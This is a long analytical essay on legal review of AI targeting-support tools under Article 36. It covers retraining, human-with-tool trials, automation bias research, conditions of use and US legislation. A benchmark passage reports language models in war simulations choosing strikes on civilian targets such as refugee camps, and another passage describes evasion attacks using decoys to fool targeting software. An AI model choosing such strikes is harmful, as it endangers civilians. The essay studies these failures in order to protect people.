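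Under Buchan's reasoning about Iron Dome, a chain that ran from satellite to gun without a pause would be one weapon system. The officer's approval interrupts the chain, which makes it easier to describe the tools as separate advisory software. That approval then becomes the reason for skipping the review, even though a lawyer conducting the review might have discovered that the officer had forty seconds to decide and no picture of the silo.

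Buchan's test for a means of warfare avoids this result, because TITAN, Prometheus and FIRESTORM all collect or process information for targeting. It could still lead to three separate reviews that miss the lost score. Klonowska's focus on methods fits the case better, since a reviewer can treat the whole path from satellite to gun as one way of fighting. The United States could do the same without changing its view of Article 36, because its policy sets out what the Pentagon must review but leaves it free to review more.

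### Five tools in one headquarters

Suppose a headquarters uses five programs. The table applies Buchan's test, Klonowska's criteria and the American rule to each.

| Tool | Means of warfare (Buchan) | Four criteria (Klonowska) | Weapon or weapon system (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Navigation map:** shows lorry drivers which roads are open | No. It plays no part in targeting | No. It adds nothing to a critical offensive capability | No. It injures nobody |
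| **Barrel forecaster:** predicts when howitzers will need new barrels | Probably not. It keeps guns working but does not process information about targets | Probably not. It rarely affects how anyone applies the law | No. It is a maintenance aid |
| **Call translator:** turns intercepted calls into English | Yes. Analysts use the translations to identify targets | Probably. Analysts depend on it, and an error can change a person's apparent status | No. It only supplies text |
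| **Harm estimator:** predicts how many civilians a strike would kill | Yes. Commanders use the figure to decide on attacks | Probably. A low figure can allow a strike to go ahead | No. It only supplies a number |
| **Target ranker:** puts suspected command posts in order of importance | Yes. It directly shapes what the force attacks | Yes. It meets all four criteria | No, unless it is an integral part of a weapon |

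The translation program shows why a general-purpose product can need legal review. In Spanish, *granada* means both a pomegranate and a grenade. If a fruit seller tells his brother on the phone that forty crates of *granadas* will arrive on Friday, a poor translation could make him look like an arms dealer, and an analyst who reads only English would have no way to notice the error. The same program does no comparable harm when headquarters uses it to translate a canteen menu, so the lawyer has to consider the use as well as the product.

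The harm estimator can both restrain attacks and enable them. It is the hardest case under Klonowska's criteria because a tool that warns about civilian deaths looks like a restraint on offensive capability. A commander who would have refused a strike without an estimate may approve it after seeing an estimate of zero. An estimator that misses night workers will therefore lead to some attacks that would not have happened without it.

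Even the barrel forecaster could change category. A worn barrel scatters shells more widely, so crews might begin to rely on the forecast to judge how close to a village they could safely fire. The program would then affect the precautions they take, and a reviewer should look at it again.

Article 36 does not fix how intensive a review must be, and much of this work could be brief. That matters because few lawyers can do it, and six months spent on the translator might delay a better harm estimator that would save lives. The lawyer could begin by asking whether a wrong output could change whom or what the force attacks, or how much civilian harm it expects. For the navigation map, the answer is normally no, and one page recording the reason would be enough. For the translator, the answer is yes, so the lawyer needs to know who checks the translations against the recordings. An American lawyer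 can ask the same thing as good practice, even though the rule in the last column does not require her to.

### When a tool becomes new again

Article 36 applies only to "new" weapons, means and methods, but software is often modified. Buchan argues that an existing item becomes new when it undergoes a material change, and that a reviewer has to judge case by case whether a change is material. In his example, a program that defends a state's own computer networks needs another review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the enemy's networks. Making a drone lighter so that it uses less fuel does not require another review.

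A change in the law can also require a new review, even if the software stays the same. For instance, a state that joined a treaty restricting AI in targeting would have to review again the tools its lawyers had already approved.

Some states and scholars want review to continue throughout a system's life. Australia's official guide provides for review of autonomous weapons from inception through acquisition to use in service. Britain's policy is to review a system again after "any change" in its use or capability, which on its face is stricter than Buchan's test. Buchan rejects the idea that AI systems need continuous review.

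Suppose the supplier of the target ranker retrains its model on new satellite images. The program has the same name, screen and purpose, so the change looks like the lighter drone. But in tests, the model mistook schools for command posts once in 200 cases before the retraining and once in 20 after it. That is surely a material change, but nobody can know about it without testing the new version. Buchan's approach therefore depends on a technical check after every retraining, which is a large part of what supporters of continuous review want. It still saves some legal work, because engineers can do the check and call in the lawyer only if the results have shifted, provided somebody has told them which shifts matter.

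It works less well for a system that keeps learning while people use it. Buchan reports that commentators call such systems "unpredictable by design". These systems have no release date on which an engineer could compare the old version with the new one, so a state would need either regular reviews or a rule that freezes the model between reviews.

A changed data source is easier to overlook because the program's code stays the same. For example, the ranker might give a building a higher score if it uses a lot of electricity at night, since command posts run radios and computers. If the power station then fails, the staff might replace the electricity records with sales of generator fuel. The largest buyers of fuel in a town without power include its hospital, which could now receive a high score. The score no longer measures the same thing, so the change is clearly material under Buchan's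 test. Under continuous review, the lawyer would ask about data sources on a fixed schedule, but this would help only if a review took place before the next strike. A duty to report any change of source would protect the hospital sooner.

The use of a general-purpose language model can change even when its software and data stay the same. Suppose a headquarters buys a model to draft letters and summarise meetings, and reasonably doesn't send it to a weapons lawyer. A few months later, an intelligence officer pastes in forty reports and asks which of six farmhouses is most likely to hold the enemy's commander. The answer is good, and by the end of the month the whole section is using the model this way.

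This case can count as a material change in Buchan's sense, because the model has acquired a new function in targeting, as Project Maven did when its operators moved from analysing video to targeting. His comparison with police software supports the same conclusion, because a reviewer assesses expected use, and targeting becomes an expected use once the section routinely uses the model to choose between farmhouses. Continuous review is of limited help because it covers systems already in the review process, and this model never entered it. Klonowska's approach gives the clearest answer, because the section has adopted a new method of choosing what to attack, even though it has bought nothing.

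It is harder to say when the duty to review arose. One officer's experiment is probably too isolated to be a method, while a whole section's routine probably is one. No contract or software release marks the change, so the lawyer will learn of it only if somebody tells her or she looks at what people are asking the model to do. If she finds out after a month, the review is already late, and the section should stop using the model for targets until she has finished the review.

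## Testing whether people can still judge with the tool

A lawyer reviewing a tool needs evidence of how it performs with the people who will use it. A supplier will probably offer an accuracy figure, such as the share of test images that the software labelled correctly. That figure describes the software alone, so it can't show whether an officer with two minutes and a queue of files would notice a wrong label.

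Suppose a headquarters wants software that finds the places from which enemy crews launch drones. The tool combines radio signals, satellite images and vehicle movements and nominates sites for attack. The district is full of orchards that farmers spray using drones, and wedding photographers fly drones there too.

### What tests of the tool alone can establish

Buchan lists four technical obstacles to reviewing AI: opacity, unrepresentative data, changing behaviour and hostile manipulation. All four could arise in a review of the orchard tool.

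The tool could pick out every launch site in its tests, but because it is opaque, no one would know whether it was responding to the antennas or to the tyre tracks beside them. Its good record may be, in Buchan's phrase, "more luck than judgement". The reviewer should ask for tests on launch sites without tyre tracks and on farmyards covered in them.

The training data may also leave out some of the conditions in which people will use the tool. If the developers recorded all their examples in January, when farmers aren't spraying, every drone signal in the data came from a soldier, and the tool will have had no training on the farmers' drones that fly in April. The reviewer needs to know when and where the developers collected the data. She also needs error rates for each season and type of land, because a single average for the year would not reveal a high error rate in April.

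If the tool keeps learning from its users after the tests, its errors can multiply. Suppose it treats each approval as proof that the nomination was right. Each farmer the staff approve by mistake then becomes an example of a launch site, and the tool nominates more farmers. The reviewer should ask what the tool learns from, and have engineers retest the tool after several weeks of simulated use.

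Finally, an enemy can interfere with the tool. Buchan distinguishes between hacking into a system to reprogramme it and "evasion attacks", which change an object's appearance so that the system misclassifies it. In his example, someone alters a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport vehicle. In the orchards, the enemy could leave cheap transmitters in barns to draw strikes onto farms or to hide the real launch sites among false ones. The most useful evidence would be a report from a team that spent a few weeks trying to trick the tool.

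In Buchan's view, technical experts must convince the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may restrict it to defensive use or stable surroundings, require direct human control at all times, or refuse approval. Requiring human control adds little to decision support, because a person already approves each target. That control protects civilians such as farmers only if the person can catch the errors that the engineers could not rule out, and tests of the software alone don't measure this ability.

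### Language models that choose targets

Benchmarks of language models' legal behaviour have the same limitation. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in simulated air wars. In each simulation, one model ran all six invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions per turn from a menu of thirty. Half of these actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, ten per model in each of three regions.

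| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Only Llama and Gemini showed a statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes. Drinkall assigned each civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected civilian casualties based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average number of expected casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

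Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even Llama chose civilian targets less than 2 per cent of the time. Drinkall accepts that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and no human officers played the same game for comparison. All three models are also old. Still, choosing to bomb a refugee camp is a clear mistake, and a reviewer should want to know that a model has done it.

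The rise over time may only reflect the simulated war getting worse. But staff may use one model through a long night, in one growing conversation, so the reviewer should ask for test sessions as long as a real shift.

In a newer benchmark, *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names and places removed. Experts in military law annotated each scenario, and a model's compliance score was the share of times it respected a legal constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on portable equipment, scored 31 per cent. The scenarios and scoring differ from Drinkall's, so the two sets of results can't show how much models have improved.

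Li and colleagues also found that models broke the law less often when they reasoned explicitly before answering. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed information from the scenarios or compressed the models to fit on smaller hardware. The reviewer therefore has to ask which version the unit will run, because a headquarters that tests the full model in a data centre and then issues a compressed one to its brigades has not tested the model they will use.

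A score of 92 per cent still means 8 violations for every 100 constraints, and neither benchmark included an officer who might catch them.

### How soldiers respond to a machine's advice

Recent experiments with military participants give mixed evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In some experiments, participants showed signs of the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. Lawyers who write about targeting tools, however, often assume that officers will suffer from automation bias.

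The largest of these studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting tool and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), written by one of the researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the tool. The gap was clearest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but he does not give effect sizes and warns that this is a single study.

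The result counts against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. It is weaker evidence that they judge well, because the comparison he describes measures willingness to approve a strike. A refusal is good judgement only if the target should not have been struck, and extra detail that leads officers to approve more strikes is an improvement only if those additional strikes are lawful. An experiment also does not settle what happened in Gaza, where journalists have reported very quick approvals.

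Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did compare right and wrong answers. In 2025 they asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made about half of the advice wrong, and in some rounds they gave none. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

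When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates adjust for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which is encouraging because a well-tested source deserves more weight. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference.

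Training may explain the cadets' better results, but this comparison can't show that it does. The public got only 52 per cent right in practice, about the same as guessing, and ChatGPT was released during the three years between the two surveys.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, and the public in 45.1 per cent. These percentages are shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, and only about half of the advice was correct. Read as a measure of distrust, the cadets' figure would therefore mean that they rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. They had got 77 per cent right in the practice rounds, so the figure more likely includes many cadets whose first answer was already correct and who had nothing to change.

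Reviewers should also worry that counting only changed answers misses cases where the tool agrees with a mistake an officer has already made. The officer keeps the same answer, so the experiment records no automation bias.

In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets in an Australian study, published as *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026). Each cadet controlled a remote gun in 12 short films and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared near friendly soldiers. Some films carried labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software. Some of those labels were wrong, but the cadets could check them against what they could see.

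The labels had no statistically significant effect. In one set of films, the cadets decided correctly 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. A second group, who saw blurred versions of the films, did best with the wrong labels, at 72.2 per cent. That is probably due to chance, since the blurred results for this set come from only 162 decisions by 27 people. The sample could also be too small to show a real effect.

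Cadets who ignore labels are safe from the wrong ones but get no help from the right ones. In the clear films, the researchers' model put the chance of a correct decision at about 94 per cent for a person in uniform with a rifle, but only 32 per cent if the same person held an oddly shaped camera. In other words, most cadets would have shot someone for holding a camera, and correct labels did not measurably help. (The researchers read their results as showing hesitation to shoot, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

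*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the journal version of the study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, offers two explanations. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust what they see for themselves. A cadet who can see a rifle doesn't need the label "rifle", but a targeting analyst often has much less to look at, and one with only a score from radio signals has nothing to compare it with.

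The choice of participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four studies all used specialists on realistic tasks. These were not military studies, but they are a good reason to test a targeting tool with the staff who will use it.

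The design of any trial should account for two older findings. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A very good tool may therefore make its users worse at catching its remaining errors. The other finding is that distrusting a tool can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

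### Other ways for human approval to fail

Automation bias is only one reason a person might approve a bad target. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* sorts the failures of human oversight into five groups, which the table below applies to the orchard tool.

| Source of failure | Example | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The tool nominates a farmer's spraying drone | Error rates on farms during the spraying season |
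| Workflow | A refusal needs a colonel's signature, but an approval doesn't | Time and signatures needed for each choice |
| Interface | The screen shows the radio signal but leaves out the tank of pesticide beside it | Facts that officers needed but could not find |
| Person | A tired officer stops opening files at four in the morning | Share of errors caught early and late in a shift |
| Outside pressure | The general wants fifty sites a day | Change in refusals after a commander sets a quota |

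The paper also uses a route planner to illustrate different ways of involving a person. The driver may be limited to accepting or rejecting one route, may choose among several, or may plan the journey with the software from the start. The paper describes the accept-or-reject arrangement as especially vulnerable to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to stop the process.

An orchard tool with two buttons, "approve" and "reject", is one such arrangement. If the officer could instead ask for a month of flights over the same orchard, she might notice that they all follow the rows of trees. But this takes longer, and the paper finds that closer cooperation between person and machine makes it harder to tell who was responsible for the result.

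### Designing a trial of people and tool together

The headquarters can look for these failures by having officers handle old cases as if they were live. The cases should come from the district's own records, and the organisers must already know what was at each site. The officers should be those who will use the tool, including those on the night shift.

Most of the tool's nominations in the test should be correct, in about the proportion the headquarters expects in use. If half the files contained an error, officers would be more alert than usual and would catch mistakes they would miss in normal operations.

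The organisers then plant several kinds of error. In one file, the tool nominates an orchard where a farmer is spraying. In another, it finds a real launch site but omits the packing shed next door, where thirty people are sorting apples. A third contains an analyst's note that repeats the tool's mistake, so that the two seem to confirm each other. A few nominations should look wrong but be right, such as a launch crew working behind a row of real beehives, to test whether officers are catching errors or just refusing anything strange.

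A comparison group works on the same sites without the tool, using the radio logs, images and vehicle records that staff use now. Without this group, the reviewer can't tell whether officers missed the farmer because they trusted the tool or because the case was too hard to judge even without it. Each officer can work some shifts with the tool and some without it, on different files, so that a few unusually good officers don't distort the comparison.

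The trial also needs realistic time pressure. Officers using the tool should work whole shifts at the pace the headquarters expects once the tool is in service, which may be much faster than today's. A slower version is also worth running to find out how much the pace matters.

For every decision, the officer writes a sentence giving her reasons, and the software logs what she opened before writing it. "Two men in uniform unload drones from a pickup at 02:10" is a reason to think the site is a military objective, while "Score 93" is not. If the log shows that she never opened the video, the first sentence doesn't count either. Asking officers how confident they feel would add little, because the Australian cadets were overwhelmingly confident even in their wrong decisions.

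The officer's reasons matter most for proportionality, where the test's organisers may have no agreed answer to mark against. They can still check whether the officer asked how many people work in the packing shed and what destroying the launch site would achieve.

A trial also needs enough planted errors to give a reliable result. If officers catch 15 of 30, their true catch rate could plausibly be between a third and two-thirds. If they catch 100 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 43 to 57 per cent. With one error in every ten files, 200 errors require 2,000 decisions. Forty officers taking just under ten minutes per decision could make them in one eight-hour shift, and would need another shift for the comparison without the tool. Using the same officers and files repeatedly makes the result somewhat less certain than these ranges suggest.

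### How volume changes the number of missed errors

A trial like this measures the share of wrong nominations that people catch. The reviewer can use it to estimate how many will get through each day:

Wrong approvals = N(1 − p)(1 − d)

Here N is the number of nominations, p is the share that are correct, and d is the share of wrong ones that people catch. Suppose the headquarters has four officers who each work eight hours a day, or 32 staff-hours in total. The tool is right 90 per cent of the time and at first produces 200 nominations a day. The supplier then makes it five times faster.

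| | 200 nominations a day | 1,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each nomination | 9.6 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Wrong nominations | 20 | 100 |
| Share caught (d) | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong nominations caught | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong approvals | 10 | 80 |

The tool is equally accurate in both columns, so testing its accuracy would show no difference. The officers catch twice as many errors as before, so counting only those catches would show an improvement.

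Volume and haste both contribute to the increase. If the headquarters hired sixteen more officers, each nomination would get 9.6 minutes again and the catch rate might return to 50 per cent, but 50 wrong nominations would still pass each day. To get back to 10, the twenty officers would have to catch 90 per cent of the errors. If the original four officers still caught only 20 per cent, the tool would have to be right 98.75 per cent of the time to reach the same figure.

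A more accurate tool may not help if people check its output less carefully. Suppose the tool still makes 200 nominations a day but is now right 95 per cent of the time. If the officers trust it so much that they catch no errors, 10 wrong nominations pass each day, the same number as before. This is an extreme case, but Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people do tend to relax in this way.

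Armed forces want these tools partly because they increase volume and save staff. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human process that identifies 100 targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people the targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Many of those 2,000 probably spent their time moving information, but a reviewer should ask which of them used to notice mistakes.

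The orchard tool could lower the error rate and still put more farms in danger, though its supporters could reply that the rate matters more than the number of errors. Suppose officers without the tool approve 30 sites a day and 3 of them are farms, an error rate of 10 per cent. With the faster tool they approve 980 sites a day, assuming they refuse no correct ones, and 80 are farms. The error rate falls to about 8 per cent, but 77 more farms a day are in danger.

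The rules on attack apply to each strike separately, so the lower rate counts in the tool's favour. But the headquarters now knows that about one in twelve approved sites is a farm, and that its officers catch more errors when they have more time. It would struggle to argue that a slower check was not feasible, at least when the strike was not urgent.

Shereshevsky also worries that a tool could lead to far more destruction without any breach of the law, even if every nomination is correct. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone, sometimes because they lacked the capacity to attack them all, and a tool could remove that limit. This is a serious concern for governments, but it gives a legal reviewer no ground to reject the tool.

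### Results that count against approval

The reviewer should write down what would count as failure before the trial begins, because afterwards the supplier and the staff could both explain away a bad result. A tool should fail if the share of approved targets that are unlawful is higher when officers use it than under present practice. It should also fail at any pace at which officers stop examining the files, even if their approvals in the trial happened to be correct, because they would no longer be verifying the targets.

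Distrust can also count against a tool. If officers routinely ignore correct warnings about the packing shed, the headquarters can't rely on those warnings as a precaution. The reviewer should then find out whether the tool gives so many false alarms that ignoring it is reasonable.

Suppose that, out of every 100 farms in the orchard trial, officers working without the tool at the present pace approve 60 for attack. With the tool, they approve 50 when they have 9.6 minutes for each file and 80 when they have 1.9 minutes. These results would be evidence for the tool at the slower pace and against it at the faster one. If the reviewer refused the tool outright, she would give up the improvement at the slower pace.

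The relevant comparison is between present practice and the practice the tool would bring about. The supplier might point to another group, which worked without the tool at 1.9 minutes a file and approved 85 of the 100 farms. Compared with that group, the tool helps at the faster pace as well. But nobody at the headquarters works that fast now or would try to without the tool.

A failed trial can also lead to changes elsewhere in the process. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* concludes that human oversight remains essential, but precautions beyond the human operator are possible and sometimes necessary. For example, the headquarters could compare every nomination with the district's register of licensed spraying drones before an officer sees it. This would remove many of the farms from the nominations, but the rest would be those whose owners had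 never registered their drones, and officers might find these harder to recognise. The headquarters would have to run the trial again with the register in place.

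## Setting conditions on how the tool may be used

In the orchard trial, the tool helped officers at the slower pace but not at the faster one. The reviewer can therefore approve it on conditions that limit what the tool may do, who may use it and how fast they may work. For each condition, she uses a finding to identify the circumstances in which the tool or its users went wrong, then instructs the unit to avoid them. Based on the finding about pace, she limits how many files an officer may examine in an hour.

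### Telling commanders what the review found

Buchan calls legal review a "dyadic process", meaning one with two parties. The reviewer decides whether a tool may enter service and tells commanders how they can use it lawfully. His reason is that proportionality and precautions depend on facts that only the commander will have, such as who is near the target at the time of the attack. The reviewer can't know those facts months ahead, but she does know where the tool makes the rules harder to follow.

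His example is a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. Tests show that it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, and far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in conditions where it is accurate. Buchan is stricter about Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes. Strikes on homes obviously endanger families, so he thinks the reviewer must require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. The reviewer should also press commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are there, or using a smaller munition.

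The ICRC's guide to legal review, which Buchan quotes, recommends attaching conditions to the approval and writing them into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. In Australia, a reviewer can find a weapon, means or method "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". The reviewer then doesn't have to choose between yes and no, but it is unclear whether a commander must follow a "consideration". A commander could take the spraying season into account, for example, and still change nothing. The reviewer should mark which items are limits and which are advice, and name the person who may waive a limit.

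In Buchan's account, most of the information goes from the reviewer to the commander, but some has to come back, because only the unit will notice that farmers have started spraying at night. Buchan also cites a 2023 meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, where participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know what circumstances the review had assumed. Without that knowledge, nobody in the unit can tell when those circumstances no longer apply.

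### What each kind of condition prevents and costs

| Condition | Failure it prevents | Operational cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks and settings | Staff use the tool in places or on targets that nobody tested | The tool stands idle on some days when it would have helped |
| Barred outputs | A label or a casualty figure settles a legal question before anyone has looked | Staff have to work out what they could have read off the screen |
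| Required source material | An officer approves a score, or relies on an old picture | Drones and analysts have less time for other work, and some targets leave first |
| Limit on volume | Officers stop examining the files | Real targets wait or go unexamined |
| Minimum staffing | Nobody monitors the tool, or one exhausted officer handles everything | Other sections lose trained people, and one illness can halt the work |
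| Training | Users miss the tool's usual mistakes or ignore its correct warnings | Officers spend days away from their posts, again after every rotation |
| Logging | Nobody can tell whether the unit kept to the other conditions | Officers spend time writing, and the unit has another secret file to protect |
| Events that trigger a new review | The tool changes while the old approval stays in force | Updates arrive late, including those that correct errors |

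Some conditions take away little useful capability. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the Maven Smart System identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Banning the use of that version in snow would have removed almost no useful capability.

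Conditions on source material are more burdensome, and their wording matters a great deal. According to Just Security, the most recent reporting on the American strike on the primary school in Minab indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If a condition requires only a warning, a hurried commander can dismiss it. The condition could instead require the software to withhold the target until somebody supplies a newer image, but that would also delay correct nominations whenever cloud kept the drones from getting a picture.

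A volume limit should depend on the number of officers at work. Four officers can examine 200 nominations a day at the slower pace of the trial, but a single officer would have 2.4 minutes for each. The limit also makes the tool's ranking more important, because if the tool nominates 1,000 sites and the officers can examine 200, the ranking determines which 800 nobody examines. Some of those may be real launch crews, so the technician who monitors the tool should check a few sites from the bottom of the list.

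The reviewer can borrow triggers for a new review from the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of substantial changes to certain autonomous weapons. It lists changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. Changes in countermeasures are easy to forget because the enemy can learn to fool the tool and its users even when neither has changed.

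### A page of conditions for the orchard tool

Suppose the orchard tool also ranks the sites it nominates, and the staff work down from the top. Even at the slower pace, officers in the trial approved half of the farms. A limit on volume is therefore not enough, and the reviewer also has to change what they look at. Her page might read:

**Launch-site ranking tool, version 3: conditions of use**

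1. **Task.** Use the tool only to find and rank possible drone launch sites in this district. Do not use it to look for people or any other kind of target.
2. **Screen.** Turn off the estimate of civilian harm, which leaves out people in packing sheds. Do not label any site "confirmed". Flag every site within 500 metres of a licensed spraying drone.
3. **Evidence.** Before approving a site, watch drone video less than 30 minutes old, or speak to a soldier who can see the site. Write down what shows that its use is military. A radio signal or a score is not enough.
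4. **People nearby.** Write down how many people you expect at the site and in the buildings around it, how you know, and why the attack justifies the risk to them.
5. **Pace.** Examine no more than six nominations an hour. Never approve sites in batches. A nomination that nobody has examined expires after 24 hours.
6. **Staff.** Keep a technician on duty whenever the tool is running. The technician does not approve targets. No officer examines nominations for more than eight hours a day.
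7. **Training.** Before using the tool, work a full practice shift on past cases with planted errors, and go through your mistakes with an instructor. Repeat this every six months.
8. **Record.** The software saves the version, the score, what the officer opened and for how long, the decision and the reasons. It does so for refusals too.
9. **Urgent cases.** If a crew is about to launch, you may take that site out of turn and write your reasons afterwards. The rules on evidence and people nearby still apply.
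10. **Stop and call the reviewer** if the supplier changes the model, a data source changes, the enemy sets out decoy transmitters, a strike hits a farm, or the share of nominations that officers refuse halves within a week.

The commander may raise the hourly limit for one day, in writing, with reasons. Nobody in the headquarters may waive the rules on evidence or on people nearby.

The evidence rule requires the most resources. If a drone needs ten minutes to reach and film a site, one officer working at the permitted pace will keep one drone busy for the whole shift. The reviewer also has no proof yet that the video will help, so she should repeat the trial with the page in force. If officers still approve forty farms in every hundred after watching the video, the page needs further revision.

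### Why "a human must approve" is an empty condition

If the reviewer had set only the condition "A human must approve every strike," the commander who approved strikes on twelve lorries in four minutes without opening a file would have complied. An inspector with the full record of that morning could not have found a breach, because the condition requires the human only to approve.

By contrast, an inspector can use the log to check whether the officer followed the evidence rule. If the log shows that she approved a site at 02:14, when the newest video was three hours old, and that she spoke to nobody, she has broken the condition, regardless of what was in the orchard. Drafters can test any draft condition by describing a lazy officer and asking whether that officer would break it.

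Officers can also satisfy a checkable condition without thinking. One may leave the video playing while she does something else, and the log can show whether she opened it but not whether she paid attention. Under an hourly limit, officers may simply wait before they click. The rule on people nearby partly guards against this, because officers must give reasons that somebody else can read. A lawyer who reviews twenty of them each week will soon notice if every answer is "none seen".

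### Conditions that Congress may set

Commanders and political advisers can also add their own limits. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), the legal adviser in British targeting considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. Legislators can set conditions for a whole armed force, and US senators proposed several sets in 2026.

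| Bill and sponsors | Main conditions | Reach over decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | A named decision-maker with the practical ability to override or end the system's work; suppliers report security breaches within 72 hours | Direct, because it covers "lethal targeting support" |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act (Coons, Reed) | Testing, monitoring and manual shutdown | Limited, because it is mainly about autonomous weapons |
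| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | A designated commander, records of target selection, tests with civilians present | Limited to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | No lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", unless the defence secretary grants a waiver | Only for targeting inside the United States |
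| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Training and design that help commanders understand a weapon and its surroundings | Limited, because it is mainly about weapon systems |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (Kelly, Cotton) | Studies of how AI affects the skills and performance of its users | Indirect, because it puts no limits on any tool |

The Gillibrand bill comes closest to the orchard tool. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes its principle as letting AI support human judgement in the gravest decisions but not replace it. An earlier bill, described in the Office of Senator Welch's *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation AWARE Act One Pager* (2024), proposed listing and assessing AI-enabled weapons, targeting and decision-support systems and sharing the results with Congress.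 It would not have limited anything the Pentagon was already doing.

The Coons and Reed bill went furthest. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of it into its draft of the annual defence bill, along with large parts of Kelly's bill on human responsibility. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require systems to record target selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. An inspector could check both. But the draft repeats the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a critic of Slotkin's bill, speaking to Responsible Statecraft, called a loophole.

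The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators had agreed on. The June provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version both chambers pass and the president signs, so an American reviewer should work from that text rather than the committee's draft.

Even with the full set of bills, she would still have to write most of her page herself. Just Security finds that none of them comprehensively defines meaningful human control or settles how much time and information an operator needs. One provision could work against her. According to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), a memo on the Coons and Reed bill describes human oversight and a manual override as necessary "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". Letting the requirement end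 at that point is reasonable for the monitoring role but not for the deciding role, because a reliable tool does not replace the person who decides.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also write conditions into its contract. Anthropic tried this, and the dispute went to court. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. According to Just Security, the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and contracted with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

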